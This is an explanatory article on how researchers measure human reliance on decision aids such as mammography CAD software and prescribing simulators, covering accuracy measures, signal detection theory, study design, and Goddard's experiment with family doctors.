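# Measuring reliance on automated advice by comparing user accuracy with system accuracy

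## What is compared when researchers set user accuracy against system accuracy?

Radiologists who read screening mammograms often use computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks areas of the image where there might be cancer. The radiologist studies the image, considers the marks, and decides whether to call the patient back for further tests. The software can miss a cancer or mark healthy tissue. Much of the research on such tools is about how much the marks change radiologists' decisions and whether they improve them.

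Other jobs have the same structure. Airport staff screen bags with an aid that flags possible weapons, family doctors prescribe with software that suggests drugs, and pilots fly with alarms that detect most but not all engine faults. In each case the aid is the *system*, and the person who makes the final decision is the *user*. Researchers often study how much users depend on a system by varying the system's accuracy and measuring the users' accuracy at each level. If users get worse when the system gets worse, researchers often interpret the drop as a sign of over-reliance. This inference needs some care, partly because "accuracy" can refer to several quantities that do not change together.

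### Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy

Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 mammograms from a group in which half the women have cancer and, with equal skill, another 1,000 from a group in which 1% do. The share of cases that contain a target, here a cancer, is the *prevalence*.

| Prevalence | Cancers called positive | Cancers called negative | Healthy cases called positive | Healthy cases called negative | Accuracy |
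|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 50 | 450 | 85.0% |
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 99 | 891 | 89.9% |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true targets that the decision-maker calls positive. It is 400 out of 500 at the higher prevalence and 8 out of 10 at the lower, so 80% either way. *Specificity* is the share of non-targets that the decision-maker calls negative: 450 out of 500 and 891 out of 990, or 90%. One minus the specificity is the false-alarm rate, 10% here. *Accuracy* is the share of all cases that the decision-maker gets right, and it differs between the rows because it is a weighted average:

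accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

At 1% prevalence nearly all the weight falls on specificity. A radiologist who called every mammogram negative would score 99% and find no cancers.

The same definitions apply to the system, and the weighting by prevalence matters when researchers deliberately make a system worse. If the sensitivity of the CAD software drops from 80% to 60% while its specificity stays at 90%, its accuracy at 50% prevalence falls from 85% to 75%. At 1% prevalence, the same drop in sensitivity lowers accuracy only from 89.9% to 89.7%, although the software misses twice as many cancers in both settings. A report that users got worse "as system accuracy fell" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the targets were and which errors the system made. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for the user and the system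 provides that information.

### Threshold and discriminability

Even sensitivity and specificity do not measure skill directly, since both depend on the decision-maker's *threshold*, the amount of evidence she needs before she calls a case positive. A radiologist who has just missed a cancer may lower her threshold and start to recall women on fainter signs. She will then find more cancers and also recall more healthy women, though she is no better at telling who has cancer.

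*Discriminability*, written d′, is how well a decision-maker separates targets from non-targets, whatever the threshold. In the usual model from signal detection theory, the evidence for targets and for non-targets follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their centres:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the radiologist in the table, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.12. If she lowers her threshold until her sensitivity is 90%, the model puts her specificity at 80%, and d′ is still 2.12. Her accuracy at 50% prevalence also stays at 85%. At 1% prevalence it drops from 89.9% to 80.1%, a loss of almost ten points with no loss of ability. (Papers on signal detection often use the word "sensitivity" for d′, which is a different quantity from the diagnostic sensitivity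 in the table.)

Systems also have thresholds, which their designers choose. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, studied software that searches sonar images for underwater mines. Designers set such software to flag objects readily because missing a mine is worse than taking a second look at a rock, but this gives operators more false alarms. The experiment compared a lower false-alarm rate with a higher one. Such a manipulation can change a system's error rates substantially without changing its discriminability.

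### Reliance, and the errors that come with it

*Reliance* is the extent to which the system's output changes the user's decision. Measuring it means comparing the user's decision with the one they would have made alone, which nobody observes in ordinary work. Experimenters approximate that unobserved decision with an *unaided baseline*, the user's accuracy on the same or equivalent cases without the system.

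Over-reliance means giving the system's output more weight than it deserves, and under-reliance means giving it less. The older human-factors terms are misuse and disuse. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a Canadian defence report, uses misuse for inappropriate reliance on an imperfect aid and disuse for neglect of what the aid can do. More recent work on AI advice tends to define the errors case by case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance then requires users to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

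Weight-based and outcome-based definitions can classify the same behavior differently. If a user follows wrong advice from a system that is right 95% of the time, and she had no way to spot the error, she over-relied by the outcome definition but may have done exactly what she should by the weight definition. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) describes the research as "rather chaotic and unstructured", and this inconsistency is a fair example of why.

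*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) defines automation bias roughly as the tendency to over-rely on automated advice. An earlier definition by the psychologists Mosier and Skitka is about thinking: people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Accuracy figures are relevant to the first definition, which is about behaviour, but researchers cannot tell from them whether a user who accepted wrong advice did so without thinking or after thinking hard.

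*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, follows Mosier and colleagues in dividing the errors this bias produces into two kinds. An *omission error* occurs when the user misses a problem because the system failed to detect it. A *commission error* occurs when the user follows a wrong directive or alarm. In mammography, a radiologist makes an omission error if she passes over a cancer because the software left it unmarked, which lowers her sensitivity. She makes a commission error if she recalls a healthy woman because of a false mark, which lowers her specificity. Radiologists also miss cancers and recall healthy women without any software, so a count of misses on unmarked cancers can include some that are not omission errors.

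Omission errors also overlap with *complacency*, a failure to monitor a system that the user takes to be reliable. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency arises when several tasks compete for the user's attention. The review proposed a single explanation for complacency and automation bias, which researchers had treated separately for years.

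### How falling accuracy became evidence of automation bias

Goddard and her co-authors systematically reviewed research on automation bias across fields, especially healthcare. They asked how often the bias occurs, what makes it more or less likely, and whether anything prevents it. They searched five databases between September 2009 and January 2010, with no limit on publication date, and narrowed 13,821 papers to 74 studies. Most of these came from healthcare and aviation, and 14 dealt with CAD. The review appeared online in June 2011, and a fuller version is the third chapter of Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012).

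The comparison of interest is between a person's accuracy when using a system and the accuracy of that system. Goddard excluded studies that reported only the system's accuracy, and studies that tested users against the system to see which did better. She also excluded studies that recorded only final outcomes, such as patients' health, without reporting how people had used the advice.

Very few studies had set out to measure automation bias, and the review accordingly accepted a wide range of outcome measures. Several concerned how people used the advice:

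- Consistency is the agreement between the system's advice and the user's decisions.
- User performance is how well the user did the task with the system.
- Peripheral behaviour covers actions around the decision, such as checking the advice against other information.
- Response bias is the user's readiness to call a case positive, which is the threshold described above.

Others concerned the influence of the advice on the decision:

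- Accuracy before and after advice exposes the *right-to-wrong switch*, in which the user changes a correct first answer to a wrong one; the review calls this a negative consultation.
- Accuracy with and without the system shows whether people who receive bad advice make more wrong decisions than a control group that receives none.
- The correlation between system accuracy and user accuracy shows whether the user's decisions get worse as the system does, with the user's sensitivity and specificity at varying levels of system accuracy as the example.

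The review also admitted analyses of error types, omission against commission, and of the reasons users gave for their errors.

Goddard's thesis puts little weight on the correlation, grouping it with the "more indirect implied measures" of automation bias. It cites three studies that found the correlation and five that counted right-to-wrong switches. Papers in other fields tend to omit this caution when they cite the review's conclusion. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, for instance, cites the review's 74 papers to show that automation bias is a robust effect across research fields. The effect may well be robust, but the 74 papers did not all measure the same thing, and some of their results require a further step before they count as bias.

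### Four families of reliance measures

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, human-factors researchers who worked on aids that help soldiers tell friend from foe, had already noticed this variety. In a 2008 conference paper, they sorted the methods in the literature into four groups: task performance, consistency with the system, behavioural indicators, and response bias. Nearly everything on the review's list fits into one of these groups.

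Task performance measures estimate reliance from how well the user does the task. Goddard describes the basic version as the difference between the user's performance when the system is right and when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. Gaps this large are hard to explain unless the suggestions influenced their decisions. A smaller gap would be harder to interpret, since a system may err on the same cases that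 people find difficult.

Researchers can also examine how user accuracy falls as system accuracy falls. This compares conditions with more and less accurate systems, whereas the basic version compares cases within a condition.

Consistency measures record how often the user agrees with the system, regardless of whether the system is correct. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* computes two such measures. Compliance is the proportion of the aid's "target present" calls on which the screener also rejects the bag. Reliance, which the paper uses in a narrower sense than the general one, is the proportion of the aid's "target absent" calls on which the screener also passes the bag. However, users can agree with a system without having looked at its advice. Suppose a user and a system each have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, with errors that are independent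 of each other, on a set of cases at 50% prevalence. They will agree on 75% of the cases even if the user never sees the system's output.

Asking users for an answer before they see the advice avoids much of this problem. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists two current measures of this type. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their initial answer for the system's. Weight of advice measures movement toward the system's answer on a continuous scale. For example, a user who first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50 has moved half the distance, which gives a weight of 0.5. Goddard classed the right-to-wrong switch as a consistency measure, and she regarded consistency measures as a more direct sign of automation bias than performance measures, which she called more inferential.

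Behavioural indicators record what the user does while making a decision, such as checking the advice against raw data or dividing attention between the system and other sources. They come closest to measuring the lack of vigilance in Mosier and Skitka's definition, but on their own they don't show whether more checking would have changed the decision.

Response bias measures are the only family of measures that includes a standard of correct reliance. Bryant explains the version that Wang, Jamieson and Hollands developed for a rifle-mounted device that sends out a laser query and waits for a reply from a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. A missing reply does not prove that the target is an enemy, because it may be a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. Suppose that half of all targets are enemies, the rest are friends, and the device gets a reply from 80% of the friends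 and from no enemies. Of 100 targets, 60 will then give no reply, and 50 of those will be enemies. A soldier who gets no reply should therefore shoot on weaker visual evidence than a soldier without the device. Once the experimenter has set the penalty for each type of error, signal detection theory gives the exact threshold of evidence at which the soldier should shoot. The experimenter compares this with the soldier's actual threshold, estimated from the rates of correct and mistaken shots. An actual threshold below the best one indicates over-reliance on the missing reply, and one above it indicates under-reliance.

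This works because researchers can set the prevalence and the payoffs in a laboratory. Staff at a screening clinic know the prevalence only roughly, and they may not agree on how many unnecessary recalls are acceptable for each cancer found.

The relation between system accuracy and user accuracy doesn't show how much reliance is appropriate. A radiologist who ignored the marks made by computer-aided detection (CAD) software would do equally well whatever the software's quality, so if her performance drops when the software gets worse, that is at least some evidence that the marks influence her. But a radiologist who gave good software exactly as much weight as its accuracy justified would also do worse if someone degraded it without telling her. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* treats measuring appropriate reliance as a more complex problem than describing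 how people rely on a system. Whether a drop in user accuracy measures reliance is therefore a separate question from whether it can show that the reliance is appropriate.

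## How is a study built so that the system's accuracy varies?

To attribute a change in users' accuracy to a change in the system's accuracy, a researcher has to control how often the system errs, which cases it errs on, and what users know about the system. If users' accuracy falls from 85% to 75%, they may have relied on a less accurate system, but the cases may also have been harder, the users may have grown tired, or the order in which they saw the errors may have affected them. The design has to rule out these other explanations.

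### Making a system worse

The easiest method is to simulate the system. The researcher writes the advice in advance, makes some of it wrong, and presents it as the output of software. Dratsch and colleagues did this in their mammography experiment. A maze-solving experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also used this method, with the AI's prediction wrong on six of thirty questions. Simulation lets the researcher set the accuracy and choose where the errors go, but it makes the study somewhat less realistic. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that Dratsch's radiologists were responding to purported algorithmic advice, so the figures don't apply directly to a deployed tool. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that many studies in the wider field simulate the AI and that the systems differ from study to study, which makes results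 hard to compare.

A researcher with real detection software can move its threshold instead. The errors are realistic because they fall on images that are difficult for the software, but sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions, so accuracy may not change. Software with the same error rates as the radiologist in the earlier example would still be 85% accurate at 50% prevalence after the same threshold shift, but its users would see half as many misses and twice as many false marks.

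Researchers can also compare systems of different quality, but such systems usually differ in more than accuracy. The AI assistants in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) were 71% and 64% accurate, and the less accurate one also stated more confidence than its success rate justified. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), differences in the AI's confidence affected users' accuracy more than differences in the AI's own accuracy did. The experiment randomly assigned 110 people to five AI conditions. In four of them, the AI was 66% accurate, but its confidence varied in how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Users' accuracy after advice rose from 67% when the score was 0.5 to 78% when it was 0.99. In the fifth condition, the score was also 0.99 and users again reached 78%, although the AI was only 55% accurate.

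Whatever the method, it is better to vary sensitivity and specificity separately. *The message matters*, a paper on CAD in mammography, summarises earlier findings that readers miss more cancers when the software fails to highlight them than when they have no software, and that incorrect cues lead to more false alarms. At 50% prevalence, cutting a system's specificity from 90% to 70% lowers its accuracy by ten points, as does cutting its sensitivity from 80% to 60%, but the first should mainly cause unnecessary recalls and the second should mainly make users miss cancers. If both change together, their effects are hard to separate. Zheng and colleagues avoided this in a mammography experiment that crossed two levels of sensitivity with two rates of false marks.

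### Who sees which system, and when

The researcher can show every user all the accuracy levels or give each user only one. Showing every user all the levels keeps differences in skill between users out of the comparison, but people carry habits from one level to the next. A radiologist who has spent the morning with poor software may double-check good software in the afternoon. Giving each user one level avoids this problem but requires many more people. *Beyond Accuracy* had 21 to 23 people per condition. Given the spread of their scores, the difference between the two 78% groups has a margin of error of about five points either way, so system accuracy could still have a modest effect.

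Habits also build up with a single system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this. They define several effects at a given point in a trial. The *immediate effect* compares users who get advice for the first time at that point with users who have never had it. The *habituation effect* compares users who have had advice all along with those first-time users. Adding them gives the *global effect*, the difference between always and never having advice:

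global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose that on the hundredth case, people who have never had advice are right 70% of the time, people seeing it for the first time 80%, and people who have had it throughout 74%. The immediate effect is +10 points, the habituation effect is −6, and the global effect is +4. A trial that estimated only the global effect would show a benefit, but not that habituation had removed 6 of the 10 points.

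Wang and Baiocchi also define a *skilling effect*, which compares users who have just lost the advice with users who never had it. This effect matters for the unaided baseline. In one common design, the researcher randomises each decision, so a doctor might see advice for one patient and none for the next. The "unaided" decisions then come from people who have used the system and may have learned from it or lost practice. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased estimates if users become more reliant over time, tire of alerts, or gradually learn when to trust the advice. They propose giving some people advice throughout and others none, while the rest gain or lose it at staggered times. Their paper is about whether users get advice, not how accurate it is, but a study that switched between a good and a bad system from case to case would have much the same problem.

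Researchers can show the advice with the case or after the user has given a first answer. A first answer provides a baseline for that person on that case and lets researchers see when the user switches from a right answer to a wrong one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) bases its definition of reliance on having the person's own prediction, because researchers can then compare the final decisions with the best possible combination of human and AI information.

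The drawback is that many cases provide no evidence about reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred when the user's first answer and the advice agree. In the earlier example of a user and a system with independent errors, the two agree on 75 cases in every 100. The user is right and the system wrong on only 12 or 13, and these are the only cases where wrong advice can lead the user to switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

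Asking for a first answer may also change how people work. Gadala's thesis *Automation Bias: Exploring Causal Mechanisms and Potential Mitigation Strategies* (2017) discusses requiring a provisional decision as a safeguard against automation bias, though this may work only against complacency and reduced vigilance. An experiment that requires a first answer could therefore prevent some of the omission errors it is meant to count. People also change answers simply because they have had more time to think (the *second-look effect*). Researchers can limit this effect by hiding the case once the advice appears, though real users can usually look back. Researchers can also check whether each change went toward the advice. They could measure the effect directly with a control group that answers twice without advice.

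### What users know about the system

Some researchers tell users how accurate the system is, and others leave them to find out. This choice can affect how carefully users check the advice. It also affects how to interpret a drop in users' accuracy, since they can hardly adjust to a change in the system's accuracy that they have no reason to suspect.

Users also learn about a system from experience. In the maze experiment, the AI got two of the ten training questions wrong, which matched its 80% accuracy in the main task. Dratsch's radiologists, by contrast, had reason to overestimate the system because it began with a run of correct suggestions. This learning can be quick. Gadala cites a study in which, after only 20 cases, radiologists could predict where CAD prompts would appear, and another in which participants relied on warnings at first and then responded more cautiously.

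Feedback after each decision helps users learn how accurate the system is. Without it, they can judge the advice only when they are fairly sure of the answer themselves. A study can reasonably include or omit feedback, but if users are still learning during a session, averaging over it mixes their early trust with their later trust, so early and late cases are worth analysing separately.

### Where the errors fall

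Two systems with the same accuracy can make their errors at different times. Goddard describes an experiment by Sanchez in which people who saw the errors at the beginning or end of a series relied on the system more than people who saw them throughout. Some researchers also report a *first-failure effect*, in which the first error reduces trust more than later ones, but the evidence is mixed. The order of the targets can matter too. A radiologist quoted in Gadala's thesis described becoming suspicious after a long run of normal films and worrying about what they had missed. Shuffling the cases separately for each user prevents any one order from determining the result.

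Case difficulty is a more serious problem because real systems tend to fail on cases that people also find hard. Users will do worse on those cases even if they never look at the advice.

Suppose a set of mammograms contains 100 easy cancers and 100 hard ones. Radiologists working alone find 90% of the easy cancers and 50% of the hard ones. The CAD software marks 80 of the easy cancers and 20 of the hard ones. Now suppose the radiologists ignore the marks.

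| | Easy cancers found | Hard cancers found | Radiologists' sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the software marked | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82% |
| Cancers the software missed | 18 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 58% |

The radiologists' sensitivity is 24 points lower on cases where the software failed, even though they did not use the software. A researcher who compared only their sensitivity on the cases where it failed and where it succeeded would wrongly conclude that they had a large automation bias.

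One remedy is to choose at random which cancers go unmarked. If the researcher removes the marks from 100 of the 200 cancers this way, the marked and unmarked groups will each contain about 50 easy and 50 hard cancers, and radiologists who ignore the marks will find about 70% of each group. A sizeable gap between the groups is then evidence that the marks had an effect. However, random errors include some that real software would seldom make. If software misses obvious cancers, users may lose trust in it faster than if it missed only faint ones, and they will catch more of its errors.

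The other remedy is to keep the realistic errors and measure how well the same radiologists, or a comparable group, read the same cases without the software. In the example, unaided radiologists find 58% of the cancers the software misses. If radiologists using the software found only 50% of them, the estimated harm would be eight percentage points. Comparing that 50% with the unaided rate of 82% for the cancers the software marks would give 32 points.

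Comparing users' total accuracy on the same cases at two levels of system accuracy also avoids the confound, since difficulty is the same at both levels. But the size of the effect still depends on which cases lose their marks. Raising the system's threshold removes marks mostly from faint cancers, which many radiologists would miss without help, while removing marks at random also removes them from obvious cancers.

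### How many errors, readers and cases

Users' responses to wrong advice are hardest to estimate for the most accurate systems, because those systems make few errors. If a system is 95% accurate, each user would have to judge about 400 cases to encounter 20 errors. The problem is worse in screening, where few cases contain a target for the system to miss. Researchers usually add more cases with targets, but Gadala lists this enrichment among the reasons people behave differently in a laboratory, along with knowing that no patient will be affected and facing no pressure to keep recalls down.

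Ceiling and floor effects can also hide reliance. If users get 98% of cases right alone, a good system can hardly raise their accuracy, however closely they follow it. If they get almost everything wrong alone, they have few right answers that bad advice could change.

A study with two levels of system accuracy can estimate the *accuracy slope*, the change in users' accuracy for each unit of change in the system's, but it cannot show whether the relationship is a straight line or a curve. Goddard mentions a U-shaped pattern in earlier work, where users did better with perfect or very poor systems than with middling ones. A study that compared only a perfect system with a very poor one could miss this pattern.

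Researchers also need to treat both the readers and the cases as samples. If ten radiologists read the same 100 mammograms, their 1,000 decisions are not independent, because some radiologists are better than others and some mammograms are harder. An analysis that treats only the mammograms as a random sample supports conclusions about the same ten radiologists reading new mammograms. To generalize to other radiologists as well, researchers need a model that includes random variation in both. Adding mammograms does little to make up for having too few radiologists.

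Averages can also hide effects in opposite directions. Gadala recommends dividing readers and cases into groups in which the system's effect is more uniform, following Alberdi and colleagues, who studied CAD in mammography. Alberdi's group also found that in 13.5% of recalls of women with cancer, the reader had not correctly identified the cancerous features. Most studies would count these recalls as successes, although a biopsy in the wrong place could still miss the cancer.

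Finally, how strongly a correlation between system accuracy and user accuracy suggests that the system affects users depends on what is compared. In a randomised experiment, the researcher sets the system's accuracy, so a difference in user accuracy between conditions is evidence that the system caused it. In ordinary work, a difference between users may have another cause, since hospitals that buy better software may also employ better radiologists. Published studies differ in their tasks, users and cases, and an easy task raises the accuracy of both people and systems, so a comparison across studies could show a strong correlation even if nobody relied on any system. When Goddard reviewed healthcare research, even this comparison was impossible, because none of the studies she found that showed automation bias stated how accurate its system was.

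### Goddard's prescribing simulation

Goddard ran her own experiment partly to fill that gap. She built a simulated prescribing aid and set it to be right 70% of the time. She took the figure from an aviation study, which suggested that below 70% users become more vigilant and automation bias disappears.

The participants were British family doctors (GPs). Goddard had calculated that she needed 72, and planned to put half of them under time pressure. A mailing company emailed 3,005 GPs, but only 119 opened the message and 23 clicked through to the study. After further appeals through colleagues, 26 doctors completed it, and Goddard dropped the time-pressure condition. The doctors had between 2 and 40 years of clinical experience, with an average of 16.

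Goddard wrote 35 short cases, had GPs and a pharmacist check them, and kept 20, half of medium difficulty and half hard. Each had a right and a wrong piece of advice. In one case, a 23-year-old man had an infected elbow after a fall. The right prescription was the antibiotic flucloxacillin with a suitable painkiller, and the wrong options were ibuprofen and similar drugs with no antibiotic.

For each doctor, the simulator randomly picked three medium and three hard cases to come with wrong advice, and it shuffled the order of all 20. This is the random assignment described above, but it also spread right and wrong advice evenly over the two levels of difficulty. The doctor read the case, typed a prescription and rated her confidence in it. She then saw the advice, chose whether to change the prescription, and rated her confidence again. To limit second looks, Goddard did not let her go back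 to the case after seeing the advice. The information page warned that some answers might be wrong, but the doctors did not learn which ones until afterwards.

The main measure was the right-to-wrong switch. The 26 doctors made 520 decisions, 364 with right advice and 156 with wrong advice:

| First answer | Final answer | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 235 | 45.2% |
| Wrong | Right | 68 | 13.1% |
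| Right | Wrong | 27 | 5.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 190 | 36.5% |

The share of right prescriptions rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, so the aid helped overall. Fifteen of the 26 doctors changed at least one right prescription to a wrong one. Doctors who were less experienced and doctors who trusted the simulator more changed their answers more often, but neither group made significantly more changes from right to wrong.

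Harmful switches, from a right answer to a wrong one, made up 5.2% of all decisions and 17.3% of the 156 decisions with wrong advice. But a doctor whose first answer was already wrong could not make such a switch. Goddard assigned the wrong advice at random, and about half of all first answers were right, so the first answer should have been right in roughly 79 of the 156 decisions. On that estimate, doctors who started with a right answer and received wrong advice switched to a wrong answer about a third of the time. By the same reasoning, doctors who started with a wrong answer and received right advice switched to the right answer about 38% of the time. The two rates are close, which fits Goddard's conclusion that the doctors showed little ability to tell good advice from bad. The doctors also missed much of the benefit of the advice, since copying every recommendation would have given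 a score of 70%.

These numbers are fairly uncertain. Each doctor had only about three chances to make a right-to-wrong switch, so comparisons between kinds of doctor have little statistical power. Goddard tested many of the results by participant as well as by decision, which allows for differences between doctors but not for the particular choice of 20 cases. No group answered twice without advice, so some changes may be second thoughts rather than responses to the advice. The scoring also required judgement. If a doctor named the right drug without a dose and then adopted a wrong dose from the advice, Goddard scored the first answer as right, so an ambiguous case counted as a right-to-wrong switch. Three experts who checked 20 of the answers agreed with the scoring reasonably well, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.7.

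The experiment used only one accuracy level, so it could show that wrong advice changed prescriptions, but not how reliance depends on the system's accuracy. The doctors might have followed a 90% accurate aid more readily, or just as readily. Counting switches at a second accuracy level would not settle this. At 90% accuracy, each doctor would see two pieces of wrong advice instead of six, so the 27 right-to-wrong switches would fall to about nine even if every doctor responded to wrong advice as before.

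## How should a user's accuracy change when the system's accuracy changes?

Users' sensitivity and specificity depend partly on how much wrong advice they receive, as did the number of harmful switches in Goddard's experiment. A less accurate system gives more wrong advice, so users' accuracy can fall even if their behaviour hasn't changed. Probability and signal detection theory can predict how far it should fall, both for a user who behaves as before and for one who makes the best possible use of the system at every level of system accuracy.

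### A user whose behaviour stays the same

Suppose a system responds to each case with either an alarm or silence. The targets then divide into those the system detected and those it missed. The user's sensitivity is the average of how often she says yes in the two groups, weighted by their size:

user sensitivity = system sensitivity × P(user says yes | target, alarm) + (1 − system sensitivity) × P(user says yes | target, silence)

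Here P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. The non-targets divide in the same way:

user false-alarm rate = system false-alarm rate × P(user says yes | non-target, alarm) + (1 − system false-alarm rate) × P(user says yes | non-target, silence)

Both equations hold for any user and any system, because they only split the cases into groups. They are the core of the *contingent criterion model*, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985. Bartlett and McCarley (2017) say in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* that this model became the usual account of how people use yes-or-no aids. The model adds the psychological claim that the user lowers her threshold after an alarm and raises it after silence.

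Now suppose that the system's sensitivity changes and the user's behaviour does not, so that both probabilities in the first equation stay fixed. Her accuracy slope for sensitivity is then the difference between them:

slope = P(user says yes | target, alarm) − P(user says yes | target, silence)

The slope measures how much the system influences the user: it is 0 if she ignores the system and 1 if she copies it. The slope for specificity is the corresponding difference for non-targets. These formulas fail if users behave differently with systems of different accuracy, or if the system tends to miss the targets that people also find hard, because the probabilities then change along with the system.

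Take a user who has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 on her own, with targets making up half of the cases. When she has the system, she says yes to 92% of targets after an alarm and 60% after silence. She says yes to 35% of non-targets after an alarm and 10% after silence. If the system's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, her results are:

sensitivity = 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.828 + 0.060 = 0.888

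false-alarm rate = 0.10 × 0.35 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.035 + 0.090 = 0.125, so specificity = 0.875

If the system's sensitivity and specificity both fall to 0.50 and she behaves as before, they become:

sensitivity = 0.50 × 0.92 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.460 + 0.300 = 0.760

false-alarm rate = 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.175 + 0.050 = 0.225, so specificity = 0.775

The user's sensitivity falls by 0.128 when the system's falls by 0.40, so the slope is 0.32, which equals 0.92 − 0.60. Her slope for specificity is 0.25, which equals 0.35 − 0.10. Her accuracy is 88.2% with the good system. With the bad system, which is no better than a coin flip, it is 76.8%. She would score 80% without any system, and would match that with a system that is about 61% accurate.

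### What an ideal user would do

Even a user who made perfect use of the system would become less accurate as the system did, because its advice would contain less useful information. We can judge the first user's drop of about 11 points by comparing it with this unavoidable loss.

The ideal user in this calculation has the same eyesight as the first user, knows how accurate the system is, and regards a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Her evidence follows the usual model of two overlapping bell curves. Her errors are independent of the system's, so a target the system missed looks no fainter to her than one it detected.

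Without the system, her sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 give a d′ of 1.683. On a scale with zero midway between the two curves, the evidence centres on 0.842 for targets and −0.842 for non-targets. When she works alone, she does best with her threshold at zero.

With the system at 0.90, nine out of ten alarms come from targets. After an alarm she should therefore say yes unless what she sees is more than nine times as likely to come from a non-target as from a target. After silence the odds are reversed, and she should say yes only if what she sees is more than nine times as likely to come from a target. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), gives the formulas that turn these odds into thresholds and error rates. The distance each threshold moves is the natural logarithm of the odds divided by the user's d′:

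2.197 ÷ 1.683 = 1.305

Her threshold is thus −1.305 after an alarm and 1.305 after silence. The share of targets that exceed each threshold comes from the standard bell curve, where Φ(x) is the proportion of the curve below x:

P(yes | target, alarm) = Φ(0.842 + 1.305) = 0.984

P(yes | target, silence) = Φ(0.842 − 1.305) = 0.32

sensitivity = 0.90 × 0.984 + 0.10 × 0.32 = 0.918

For non-targets, the two probabilities are 0.68 after an alarm and 0.016 after silence. Her false-alarm rate is 0.10 × 0.68 + 0.90 × 0.016 = 0.082, so her specificity is also 0.918.

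When the system's sensitivity and specificity fall to 0.50, an alarm is as likely for a non-target as for a target. The odds are 1 to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so neither threshold moves. The ideal user ignores the system and scores 80%, as she would alone.

The table compares the two users at these levels and three in between.

| System's sensitivity and specificity | Accuracy of the user whose behaviour stays the same | Accuracy of the ideal user |
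|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76.8% | 80.0% |
| 60% | 79.6% | 80.7% |
| 70% | 82.5% | 82.7% |
| 80% | 85.3% | 86.3% |
| 90% | 88.2% | 91.8% |

When the system's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, the first user's accuracy falls by 11.4 points and the ideal user's by 11.8. A researcher who tested only those two systems and looked only at the slope could not tell the users apart, and might even conclude that the ideal user was slightly more dependent. Comparing each user's accuracy with the unaided baseline distinguishes them, because only the first user ends up below it.

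The first user's reliance is nearly ideal when the system is 70% accurate. Her answers imply thresholds of about −0.51 and 0.51, and the best thresholds for a 70% system are −0.50 and 0.50. So the same behaviour is over-reliance with the 50% system, about right with the 70% system and under-reliance with the 90% system. With the 90% system she scores eight points above her unaided baseline, but she would have scored higher by copying every answer.

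The ideal user also follows more of the wrong advice. Of 1,000 targets, the 90% system misses 100. The ideal user misses 68 of those, although she would have missed only 20 of them alone, and the first user misses 40. Of the 900 targets the system detects, the ideal user misses only 14 and the first user misses 72, which brings their totals to 82 and 112. Counting only the errors that followed wrong advice would therefore rank the first user above the ideal user, even though the ideal user misses fewer targets overall.

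All this assumes that the ideal user knows how accurate the system is. Suppose she has set her thresholds for the 90% system, and the experimenter secretly replaces it with the 50% one. She keeps saying yes to 98.4% of targets after an alarm and 32% after silence, and her accuracy falls to 65%, far below her unaided baseline and well below the first user's 76.8%. Given what she knew, she made no avoidable mistake. Accuracy below the baseline is therefore good evidence of over-reliance only if the user was told about the change or had a fair chance to notice it.

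### Costs, prevalence and the size of the shift

The example used equal costs and 50% prevalence to keep the arithmetic short. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the general rule. Call the *required ratio* the number of times likelier the user's evidence must be to come from a target than from a non-target before she says yes. Without a system, the best value is:

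required ratio = (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

where each cost is measured against the correct decision for that kind of case. After an alarm, the user multiplies this by the system's false-alarm rate divided by its sensitivity. After silence, she multiplies it by the system's specificity divided by its miss rate. For the 90% system, these factors are one-ninth and nine.

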